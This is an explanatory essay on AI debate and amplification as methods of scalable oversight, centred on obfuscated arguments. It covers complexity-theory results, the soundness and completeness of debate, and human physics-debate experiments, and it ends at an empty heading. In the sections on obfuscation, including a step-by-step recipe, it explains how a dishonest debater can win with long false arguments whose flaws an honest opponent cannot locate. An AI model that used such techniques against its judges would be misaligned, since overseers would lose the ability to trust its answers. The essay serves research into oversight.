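# Obfuscated arguments and the limits of AI debate and amplification

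## What are debate and amplification, and how capable were the resulting systems meant to be?

Debate and amplification are two proposed methods for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. OpenAI researchers published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, whose verdict sets the reward each system receives in training. In amplification, a system learns to imitate a person who has many copies of the system as assistants, and the process repeats as the system improves. Both belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The best-known obstacle to both is the obfuscated argument, a long, false argument whose single flaw neither debater can find. How serious that obstacle is depends on what the inventors expected the methods to achieve.

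### Why a person cannot simply grade the answers

A learning system needs a training signal that indicates whether it did well. In Go, a program can compute the winner. For labelling photographs, a person supplies the label. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks for which neither source works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks or understand enough of the situation to judge whether someone else did them well. Economic outcomes would provide a signal, but only years later.

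People could grade the answers anyway, but this would reward answers that look good to them, whether or not they are right. In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared this in *Writeup* to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong physics. Christiano and colleagues worry about the same problem at scale, where a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them.

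Cost matters too, even where a person could do the grading. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Training a model to draft contracts would mean paying experts to read an entire contract for every training example.

One could train a second system to point out flaws. But a claimed flaw may also be wrong or hard to judge, so somebody has to criticize that claim, and so on. Debate lets this series of criticisms continue without cutting it short.

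### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, but neither system has to lie, since both may give the same answer. During training, a model that predicts the judge's verdicts can replace the human judge most of the time. After training, the debate can stop at the opening answers.

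"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge can decide without hearing about beaches or hotel prices, because if Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell whether a strong program's opening move is good, but can count the score after two equally strong programs have played the game out.

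Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Barnes and colleagues gave the game a stricter, recursive shape. In its simplest version:

1. One debater states an answer.
2. That debater offers a decomposition, a handful of subclaims that together imply the answer.
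3. The opponent chooses one subclaim to dispute.
4. The disputed subclaim becomes the new main claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 until the claim is small enough for the judge to check. The verdict on that small claim settles the whole debate.

Splitting every claim this way would produce an argument tree whose leaves are the last, smallest claims. A debate follows one path from the root to a leaf.

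Barnes and colleagues illustrate debate with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this claim, the dishonest debater must give counts for the two halves of the range that add up to nine, and claims five primes up to 10. The honest debater says there are four. The dishonest debater then supports the count of five by claiming two primes from 6 to 10, and the honest debater says there is one. The judge checks those five numbers, finds only 7, and rules for the honest debater without having counted anything else.

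### A million steps in twenty rounds

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to any step-by-step computation. In a computation with 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, a judge can check any one step and read a description of the computation's state at any moment, but cannot check every step. Both debaters accept the starting state, but the dishonest one claims a false final state.

In the first round the dishonest debater must state what the computation looked like at the midpoint, after step 524,288. If the claimed state is false, the honest debater disputes the first half, and if it is true, the second half. Either way, the disputed half starts from a true state and ends in a false one, so the next round can proceed in the same way.

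| Rounds played | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

After twenty rounds the stretch is a single step with a true beginning and a false end. The judge checks that step and sees that it is wrong. A true claim passes the same check whichever halves the opponent picks, because all its intermediate states are true and so every step is correct. Each extra round doubles the length the debate can cover, so a hundred rounds would cover about 10^30 steps.

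The example requires the computation to be deterministic. Irving and colleagues note that if the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible even though the end result is extremely improbable. The example also requires the honest debater to know whether the midpoint is true, which means having somehow worked out half a million steps.

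### The amplification cycle and HCH

Amplification starts from the same idea of splitting a question up, without the opponent. Christiano and colleagues describe a cycle for a person H and a model X:

1. H receives a question, writes a subquestion, and gets an answer to it from X. After a fixed number of subquestions H writes an answer to the original question.
2. A helper model learns to predict H's moves, that is, which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies. This takes much less data than learning the whole task.
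3. The helper model and X together answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X trains on those questions and answers until it can give the answers directly, in one go. Then the cycle runs again with the improved X.

At first X answers at random and gives H no useful help, so X only learns to copy the answers H can give alone. In the next stage H has assistants who know those simple answers, so H can handle questions that break down into them, and X learns those answers too. At each stage H with assistants is a little better than X alone, and X keeps learning to match that combination. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger writes the combination of a person and a model M as Amp(M), so the method is to repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

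The ideal that this process approaches is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes explained it as answering a question with the help of copies of yourself, each of whom can ask further copies, and so on. For the holiday, one copy looks up flights, another climates and another travel restrictions. These copies form a tree. A model that imitates one person alone corresponds to a tree with one level, a model that imitates a person with such assistants corresponds to a tree with two, and each further cycle adds a level. With five subquestions per person and ten levels of assistants, a single answer represents about 12 million consultations. HCH is attractive for safety because every position in the tree holds a person who is trying to give a good answer.

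Debate and amplification thus use the same kind of tree. Debate follows one path down it, while amplification imitates larger and larger pieces of it. In amplification, a person or a model of a person picks the subquestions, whereas in debate they are picked by an opponent with a motive to find the weak point. Irving and colleagues therefore argue that debate can still work when people could not find the telling subquestion themselves.

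Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Systems trained with amplification learned almost as quickly as those trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The researchers acknowledge that, because a hand-written program took the person's role, the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real problems.

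### What the theory promised

To say how far beyond the judge these methods could reach, Irving and colleagues borrowed from complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources that answering them takes. An amount of work is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and theorists treat this as the rough boundary of the feasible. Exponential work, which may double with every added symbol, soon outruns any computer. Five classes matter here, each containing the ones before it:

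- **P** holds the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- **NP** holds the questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **MA** is like NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and may err in a minority of cases.
- **PSPACE** holds the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
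- **NEXP** holds the questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in exponential time, and that evidence may itself be exponentially long.

Now replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers the question q unaided, it reaches P, which Irving and colleagues liken to learning from human labels. If one AI system proposes an answer x and H checks it, the reach is NP, the analogue of training on human approval. Add an opponent who replies y, and the question becomes whether there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) comes out "yes". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

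∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

By a standard theorem, the questions of this form with polynomially many turns are exactly those in PSPACE. This gives the 2018 result that for every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play in debate yields the correct answer. The million-step example is a small case. A debate of polynomial length can check exponentially many steps, provided each state is short enough to write down.

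Amplification is similarly powerful in theory, since PSPACE also describes recursion to polynomial depth. Hubinger proved in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that perfectly trained amplification can answer every question in PSPACE, even when the copies can exchange only short messages. He later extended the result to EXP, the questions answerable in exponential time, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

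Debate stops at PSPACE because the states of harder computations are too long for the judge to read. A dishonest debater can then describe the midpoint state vaguely and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved from before it knew which half would be disputed. If the copy answers consistently, the opponent has in effect committed to one complete state, and the debaters can keep halving the computation. If it does not, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

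Both results assume debaters with unlimited computation, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still states this condition for the PSPACE theorem. No one expected trained models to meet it. According to Barnes and Christiano in *Debate update*, the hope was that models would have internal shortcuts for problems whose human-judgeable arguments are astronomically long, and could expand only the disputed part for the judge. In December 2020 they concluded that this was too optimistic, because debate can only solve problems in MA when the honest debaters have limited computation.

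Complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, but human judges have fixed limits of time and attention, so a problem's class does not determine whether a person can solve it. A commenter on Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that he could solve a tiny problem from a hard class by hand but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, though that problem is in P. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They concluded that the supervision signal need not be what limits a system.

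### Soundness, completeness and the unconstrained system

Two guarantees make the promise precise. Soundness means that a wrong answer does not win. Completeness means that a correct answer can win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state them with probabilities for a debate in which A argues for "yes" and B for "no":

- Completeness c: if the true answer is "yes", an honest A wins with probability at least c, whatever B does.
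- Soundness s: if the true answer is "no", a dishonest A wins with probability at most s, however A plays against an honest B.

They require c to be above one half and s below it. Any fixed gap is enough, because repeating the debate widens it. If the honest side wins two-thirds of debates, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is wrong less than once in a thousand times. Their definition also gives the honest debater a fixed computing budget and the dishonest one unlimited computation, which is a much harsher test than the 2018 setting, where both had unlimited computation.

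Neither guarantee establishes how capable the trained system will be. The natural comparison is with an unconstrained system, a comparable model trained without having to justify its answers through debate or amplification. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters at equilibrium would be "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI". They recognised that debaters could clearly fall short of this because arguing for an answer may take more capacity than knowing it. But they suggested that looking for objections to one's own position is a good way to think anyway, and that people may not want to use answers that nobody can explain. Barnes and Christiano set a stricter aim, that whenever a model can efficiently find the correct answer, the training method should favour that answer while using a manageable amount of human judgement and computation. A method reaches its performance limit when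 this stops being true. The limit is measured by comparing the hardest questions on which the method still rewards the correct answer with those the unconstrained system can answer.

Part of the gap between what a model knows and what debate draws out was foreseeable from the start. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that debate suits knowledge a model can lay out as explicit reasoning, but is extremely inefficient at drawing out a hunch based on all its training data. The judge would have to go back through the data to check such a hunch.

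A method can fall short of the unconstrained system by rewarding wrong answers, which is a failure of soundness, or by rejecting correct ones, which is a failure of completeness. Either failure is easy to avoid alone, since a judge who rejects every argument is perfectly sound and one who accepts every argument is perfectly complete. Unsound methods teach a model to produce convincing falsehoods, while incomplete ones teach it to drop true answers that it cannot defend, making it weaker but not deceptive. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance fine and successful lies potentially disastrous. Some later designs reflect this preference. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, is designed to err on the side of safety by rejecting some arguments that may well be correct. But Irving and colleagues also warned that developers are less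 likely to use debate if it makes a system noticeably weaker than its unconstrained rivals.

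## What is an obfuscated argument, and why can an honest opponent not refute it?

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer, with very few false steps, that neither debater can find with the computation available. Both debaters know that the answer is wrong. In training they are usually copies of one model, so they share the same knowledge. The honest debater still cannot win reliably, because it must show the judge a specific false step and knows only that the argument contains one.

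Irving and colleagues give an example in which debate works as intended. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice rejects the proof and says its first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob says that this lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until their disagreement narrows to one small inference, which the judge can check without understanding most of the words in it. Alice cannot switch to another lemma, because she has claimed that this one is the first mistake.

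All of this depends on Alice being able to name a lemma. Suppose she has worked out some other way that the theorem is false, but has no idea where in those thousands of pages the proof goes wrong. She can tell the judge that there must be a mistake, but a dishonest Alice could say the same thing about a correct proof.

### The conditions

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a class of dishonest arguments that they saw no way to distinguish from a class of honest ones.

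| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is correct |
| Flaws | A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid | There are none, but the argument is so complex and conjunctive that fairly few would be enough to make it invalid |
| Size | So large that no naive search is likely to hit a flaw | So large that a random search could not find a flaw if there were one |
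| What the opponent says | Each step has a small chance of being wrong, and I don't know which one is | There are enough flaws to sink the argument, and I don't know where they are |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

An argument is conjunctive if all its steps have to hold for the conclusion to follow, as in a chain of five deductions. A court case built on five independent witnesses is not conjunctive, because it can still succeed without one of them.

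In both columns the judge reads a complicated argument. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks a hundred steps at random will find no false step 9,999 times out of 10,000, and the same checks on a flawless argument would look no different.

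So the judge needs some rule for objections that don't say where the flaw is. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues were using at the end of 2019, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. This gives up soundness because, as they already saw, a dishonest debater could exploit it by making up a "very large and slightly flawed argument". Rejecting any long argument whose opponent insists that it has a flaw somewhere would instead give up completeness, since a dishonest debater could then defeat every long honest argument.

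The honest debater might have another reply, which is that if the argument contained a flaw, the opponent would have found it by now. A judge who believed this could treat the opponent's failure to name a flaw as good evidence that there is none. Barnes and Christiano therefore add one more condition, that the honest debater cannot convince the judge of this. There are three ways in which that can happen:

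- It isn't true, because the honest argument really is too large for the opponent to search.
- It may be true, but the honest debater doesn't know whether it is.
- The honest debater knows that it is true, but for a reason that debate cannot convey, such as an intuition formed by seeing many examples.

A "scrutable" argument is one in which the model could find a flaw if there were one. The problem therefore arises when every argument that people can follow is inscrutable to the model, and also when a scrutable argument exists but the model cannot convince the judge that it is scrutable. In the second case, the honest debater has a good argument but cannot get credit for it.

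### A number nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. The debaters argue about whether it is composite, meaning that it has a prime factor smaller than itself.

One can know that a number is composite without knowing its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation never uses the factors 7 and 13. Tests of this kind are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but finding the factors of such a number can be infeasible.

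The honest debater reports that a test T shows RSA-2048 to be composite. To support this, the debater offers a proof that a lemma L is true and that L implies T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. They choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side.

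(Taken literally, this gives the honest debater a way out. The two primes lie on opposite sides of the square root of RSA-2048, so one of the two claims is always certain to be false. To repair the example, let both claims cover only the numbers up to the square root. That range contains exactly one prime factor, so exactly one claim is false.)

Now the honest debater has to say which claim is false. A debater who could always do this could split the range containing the factor at a new X, pick the correct half, and repeat until one number was left. That would take about a thousand splits, since the smaller prime has at most 1,024 binary digits. Reliably objecting to the right claim would therefore amount to factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater can at best reply, "one of your two claims is false, because my own argument is good, but I don't know which".

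The dishonest debater can likewise say that either L is false or it doesn't imply what the honest debater says it does, and claim not to know which. If both sides keep expanding their steps, each argument ends in a small statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls only very probably correct. That statement is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest argument it is wrong only on the rare occasion when the debate happens to land on the factor.

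Barnes and Christiano treat this example as a simple illustration, not a real threat to debate. The two arguments look quite different, and a proof that a primality test works is much easier to examine than RSA-2048 is to factor. The honest debater could probably explain this to the judge, who would then count the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof as evidence but disregard the honest debater's failure to find the factor, so the extra condition would not hold. When Filan objected in an interview that checking whether a number is prime is easy, Barnes replied that the proof in this case is short, but that in general both debaters can claim their opponent's argument has a flaw that would take too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so even in mathematics the failure to find an error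 can mislead.

### A false claim with one false leaf

The factoring example relies on a famous hard problem. Barnes and Christiano also show how to build an obfuscated argument in plain logic for any false claim F.

The construction uses logical implication, written ⇒. The statement P ⇒ Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false.

The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

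- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. The flaw is in (1) if A is false and in (2) if A is true, so an honest debater who cannot tell whether A is true does not know which claim to dispute.

Whichever claim the honest debater disputes, the dishonest debater splits it again with another 50% statement, B for claim (1) or C for claim (2):

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
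- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair implies the claim above it. If B ⇒ A is true, and B ⇒ A implies A, then A is true. So the honest debater cannot object to the argument's structure, and the flaw must be in one of the four leaves.

Suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2), because anything implies a true statement. If B is true, then (1.1) is false because B ⇒ A has a true premise and a false conclusion, and (1.2) is true because its premise is false. If B is false, then (1.1) is true because its premise is false, and (1.2) is false because its premise is true and its conclusion, A, is false.

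Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, but A ⇒ F is false. The same reasoning with C in place of B shows that (2.1) is false if C is true and (2.2) is false if C is false.

| A | B | C | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
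| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |

Every row contains exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, each row has a probability of one quarter, so the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the four places.

B ⇒ A is used as a subclaim because it is true whenever A is. Each split turns a true claim into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false, so at depth k exactly one of the tree's 2^k leaves is false. Using B alone would be simpler, but with B and B ⇒ A as the subclaims, B could be false even when A was true, and the tree would have additional false leaves for the honest debater to find.

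At depth 10 that means one false leaf in 1,024, and at depth 20 one in 1,048,576. The same halving lets a judge check a computation of a million steps in twenty rounds, because the honest debater knows the true state of the computation at every midpoint and so always disputes the half that contains the error. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has to guess at each split, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

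The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the flaw is either, and doesn't have to write out a million leaves. The debate follows a single path, so over twenty rounds the debater needs only twenty statements that nobody can settle.

The tree doesn't fully model real debates, because its leaf (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is no easier to check than A itself, while a real debate has to end in a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The tree shows how the location of a flaw can get lost, but a dishonest debater who wants to hide a flaw this way in ordinary language also has to find subclaims that get simpler.

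### The recipe for ordinary arguments

Barnes and Christiano describe how to do that, in roughly these steps:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it has enough substance to help your case if you are allowed to assume it when it is false.
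4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer. When your opponent disputes either part, start again with that part.

The logical subclaim B ⇒ A fits step 2 because it is certain to be true if A is true and 50% likely to be true if A is false.

Suppose both debaters know that a bridge design is unsafe, because they have learned from thousands of designs to recognise bad ones. The dishonest debater claims that the wind load on the deck stays within its limit, and that if it does, the bridge is safe. The first claim is false if the wind load is the problem, and the second is false if the problem is something else, such as the foundations. The honest debater can recognise a bad design but can't tell from that which claim is false.

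If the honest debater disputes the wind load, the dishonest debater may well be defending a true claim from then on, which is easy. If the honest debater disputes the other part, the debate continues as if the wind load were correct. If it isn't, the dishonest debater has gained a false premise that nobody will return to. After many rounds, Barnes and Christiano write, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims to argue from, which should make a false conclusion easy to defend.

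Their rules let the honest debater express uncertainty exactly. Debaters give probabilities, and each answer about an opponent's claims assumes that the opponent's previous answers are right. The honest debater can therefore say that the wind-load claim is 50% likely to be true, and that if it is true, there is no chance that it makes the bridge safe. This correctly describes what the honest debater knows, but it doesn't show the judge where the flaw is. A reader of their post noticed that, in one of its examples, anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities as the honest debater.

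Cross-examination, which was part of the rules by then, doesn't solve the problem either. It catches a debater who means different things at different times, but an obfuscated argument can be completely precise, and a saved copy of the dishonest debater would give the same answers every time without knowing where the flaw was. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces its answer. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". That doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, which the opponent recognizes as a lie at once but cannot refute.

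### Can the judge learn to recognise these arguments?

If obfuscated arguments had some distinctive feature, the judge could simply discount them. Several proposals rest on this idea.

The most direct remedy is to forbid this style of argument. Barnes told Filan that the rules of a debate can ban particular types of argument, and that monitors can look out for anything fishy. A ban would probably deal with the RSA-2048 argument, which depends on a well-known hard problem. But Barnes said that these arguments don't have to look cryptographic. A debater can make a series of confusing claims about physics and keep supporting each with others, so that there must be a mistake somewhere but nobody can find it. Banning long, conjunctive arguments would work no better, since Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can also end up long and fairly conjunctive.

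One could also require debaters to argue from their real reasons. The dishonest debater doesn't believe in the bridge, so its argument about wind load cannot be the reasoning behind its answer. But an honest debater often fails this test too. A model may have reached the correct answer through shortcuts and instincts that the judge has no reason to trust. To persuade the judge, it has to justify those instincts or lay out the whole argument without them, and the result may look nothing like the way it found the answer. An expert explaining something to a layperson has the same problem, because the layperson lacks the concepts that made the expert's reasoning short. This seems the strongest of Barnes and Christiano's answers, because it gives a reason to expect honest arguments to look artificial too.

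A reader of their post suggested a third remedy, in which the honest debater starts a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical study of when debate leads to true answers, had already proposed a meta-debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. They warned that it could be even harder to judge than the original question. Barnes and Christiano called such a debate the obvious next step but had a similar concern. The honest debater may be suspicious because, after many physics problems, one approach feels messy and another feels clean. Debate is bad at bringing out this kind of knowledge, which comes from patterns in past examples, so the new debate runs into the same difficulty it was supposed to solve.

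Whether an argument looks suspicious to the judge also depends on what the judge knows. Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy, because she has some idea of which approaches are usually simpler. In a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The same reader summarised the finding as follows: an expert can usually build a flawed case that doesn't immediately look suspect and whose flaw an equally good expert cannot find. Barnes and Christiano agreed, but added that the case only has to look unsuspicious to the judge. The opposing expert may find it very suspicious and still be unable to explain why.

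A distinguishing feature may still exist. Barnes and Christiano say that they cannot see one and that there doesn't seem to be an obvious one. They leave open that someone might find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. Limiting debaters to that class would avoid the problem.

### Earlier versions of the worry

Irving and colleagues raised part of the problem in 2018, when they asked whether a debater could "sneak in a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw" without the other debater pointing it out. Obfuscated arguments cannot exist in their theory, because a debater with unlimited computation would search every leaf of the argument and find the false one.

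Kovařík and Carey studied a related tactic, stalling. In their model, the world is a long list of features, the question is about a function of those features, and each argument reveals the value of one feature. The judge updates correctly on everything revealed but will hear only a fixed number of arguments. Both debaters know every feature.

Kovařík and Carey allow stalling by adding pairs of features to the question, each pair consisting of an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. While both are unknown, they don't affect the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals that the problem is present, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that the fix is present too. In a harsher version, explaining away one problem takes several turns. If each debater has five turns and each problem takes three to explain away, the honest debater doesn't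 have time to deal with two problems, and the judge is left with a wrong impression.

The honest debater in this model can answer every point but lacks the time. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate in their model leads to the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. Against an obfuscated argument, extra turns help only if there are enough to search a large part of the tree. Kovařík and Carey come closer to describing obfuscation when they note that, if debaters play imperfectly, one who is losing might complicate the debate on purpose to make the outcome more random, as players do in Go. They suggest modelling this with debaters who have different computing budgets, but do not develop the model.

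Their model also shows why honest arguments are vulnerable to the strict rule. If the correct answer is that all K features are present, an honest debater has to reveal every one of them to prove it, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid helping.

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had identified their next problem as arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. Barnes and Christiano said the only new thing in their 2020 post was the observation that people debating in ordinary language could often create such arguments, in a form that seemed hard to distinguish from honest play. If so, fairly general dishonest strategies can exploit the weakness, and it isn't limited to special cases like factoring. The evidence came from debates about physics problems. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged from looking at them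 that the method would work with practice, but had not robustly shown this by experiment.

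## What happened when people held such debates?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues reported one simple experiment, on images of handwritten digits, and left the rest of their plans for later. The physics debates took place at OpenAI between mid-2019 and the end of 2020, with people in place of AI systems. One person argued for the correct answer to a physics question, another argued for a wrong one, and a judge who knew little physics picked between them. Barnes told Filan that debate is convenient to study this way because it needs only three people. Amplification with a tree of 30 questions would need 30 people, because no participant should see the whole tree.

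Barnes and colleagues reasoned that if a set of rules can't make human experts honest in front of a lay judge, it will probably also fail with a superhuman system. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They acknowledged that rules that worked with people might still fail with superhuman debaters.

### The questions and the judges

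Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful understanding but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

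The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters could answer reliably, and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies didn't qualify. Videos clearly show what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation, and they didn't expect debate to work for answers that rest on observation alone. The team discovered that several other questions were underspecified when someone trying to write the dishonest argument found a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer.

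To keep debates from turning into arguments about wording, Barnes and Christiano added a question-definer, who explains what the question means and knows about as much physics as the judge. The question-definer sees some similar problems and the debaters' queries about the wording, but not the debate or the answer.

Finding good judges was harder. At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They would compare these judges' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and people who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. But the workers rushed, and the debates weren't reliable even with very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question. The team then dropped the statistical comparison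 and looked for failures in the rules, mostly by debating among themselves. This was faster, but it meant the project produced a list of failures and fixes rather than accuracy figures.

Judges recruited later through Positly, another online service, were also often inattentive or poor at critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano therefore gave candidates a short test and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. They needed judges who could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

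### One loophole after another

In the free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the point. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "density varying" meant and replied with a question. Judges found it hard to track which questions were still open.

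The team responded with structured rounds, which narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, as in the prime-number debate. Both debaters write at the same time, each supporting their position with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters. Each can object to the other's claims, and the other can concede or contest each objection. To make the test harder, the 2019 version let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection the next round would address.

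This let the dishonest debater break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were all true but misleading together. The honest debater had to attack one claim, and none of them was false. So every round now included a meta-question about which answer was better given everything said in that round, and the honest debater could choose to dispute that instead. The debaters also stopped arguing about whether a claim was true, because some claims have no clear truth value. "The king of France is bald" is an example, since France has no king. Instead, the judge decided which of two answers to a question was better.

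Ambiguity was a bigger problem, because 250 characters are rarely enough to explain a concept precisely. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, but this doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The debater could defend each step of the argument with whichever meaning made that step true.

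Cross-examination forces the opponent to commit to one meaning of a term. The honest debater can ask a saved copy of the opponent which meaning was intended, repeat the question about ten times, and show the judge the most damaging answer. People can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could go back to where the term first appeared and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer.

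Debates could also get stuck on one question. If chance decides who picks the next topic, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless. The remedy was a recursion payment, a small part of the score that a debater gives up to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, reach it and win back more than they lost, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

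The last of these problems came from letting debaters express uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest figure looks better in the 98 cases out of 100 where the claim turns out to be true, so training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to overstate their confidence. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. Compared with the honest debater, the overconfident one then gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, an average loss of almost 0.09 points per claim.

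### Why none of these rules stops obfuscation

Barnes told Filan that judges would be guessing if they chose which part of a debate to examine, whereas the debaters know which mistake is real. The rules make use of that knowledge.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that answered it | What the honest debater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Dodged questions | Structured rounds | Which claim is weak |
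| Misled the judge with true claims | Meta-question | That the claims don't support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a term | Cross-examination | Which part fails under each meaning |
| Returned to the same point forever | Recursion payments | Which dispute will expose the mistake |
| Overstated their confidence | Scoring rules | Which claims the opponent is too sure of |

When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater doesn't know which of its claims are false. The meta-question of whether the claims imply the answer doesn't help, because they do. The debater can give something up to choose the next topic, but it still has to guess which claim to challenge.

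### A dishonest argument about two pipes

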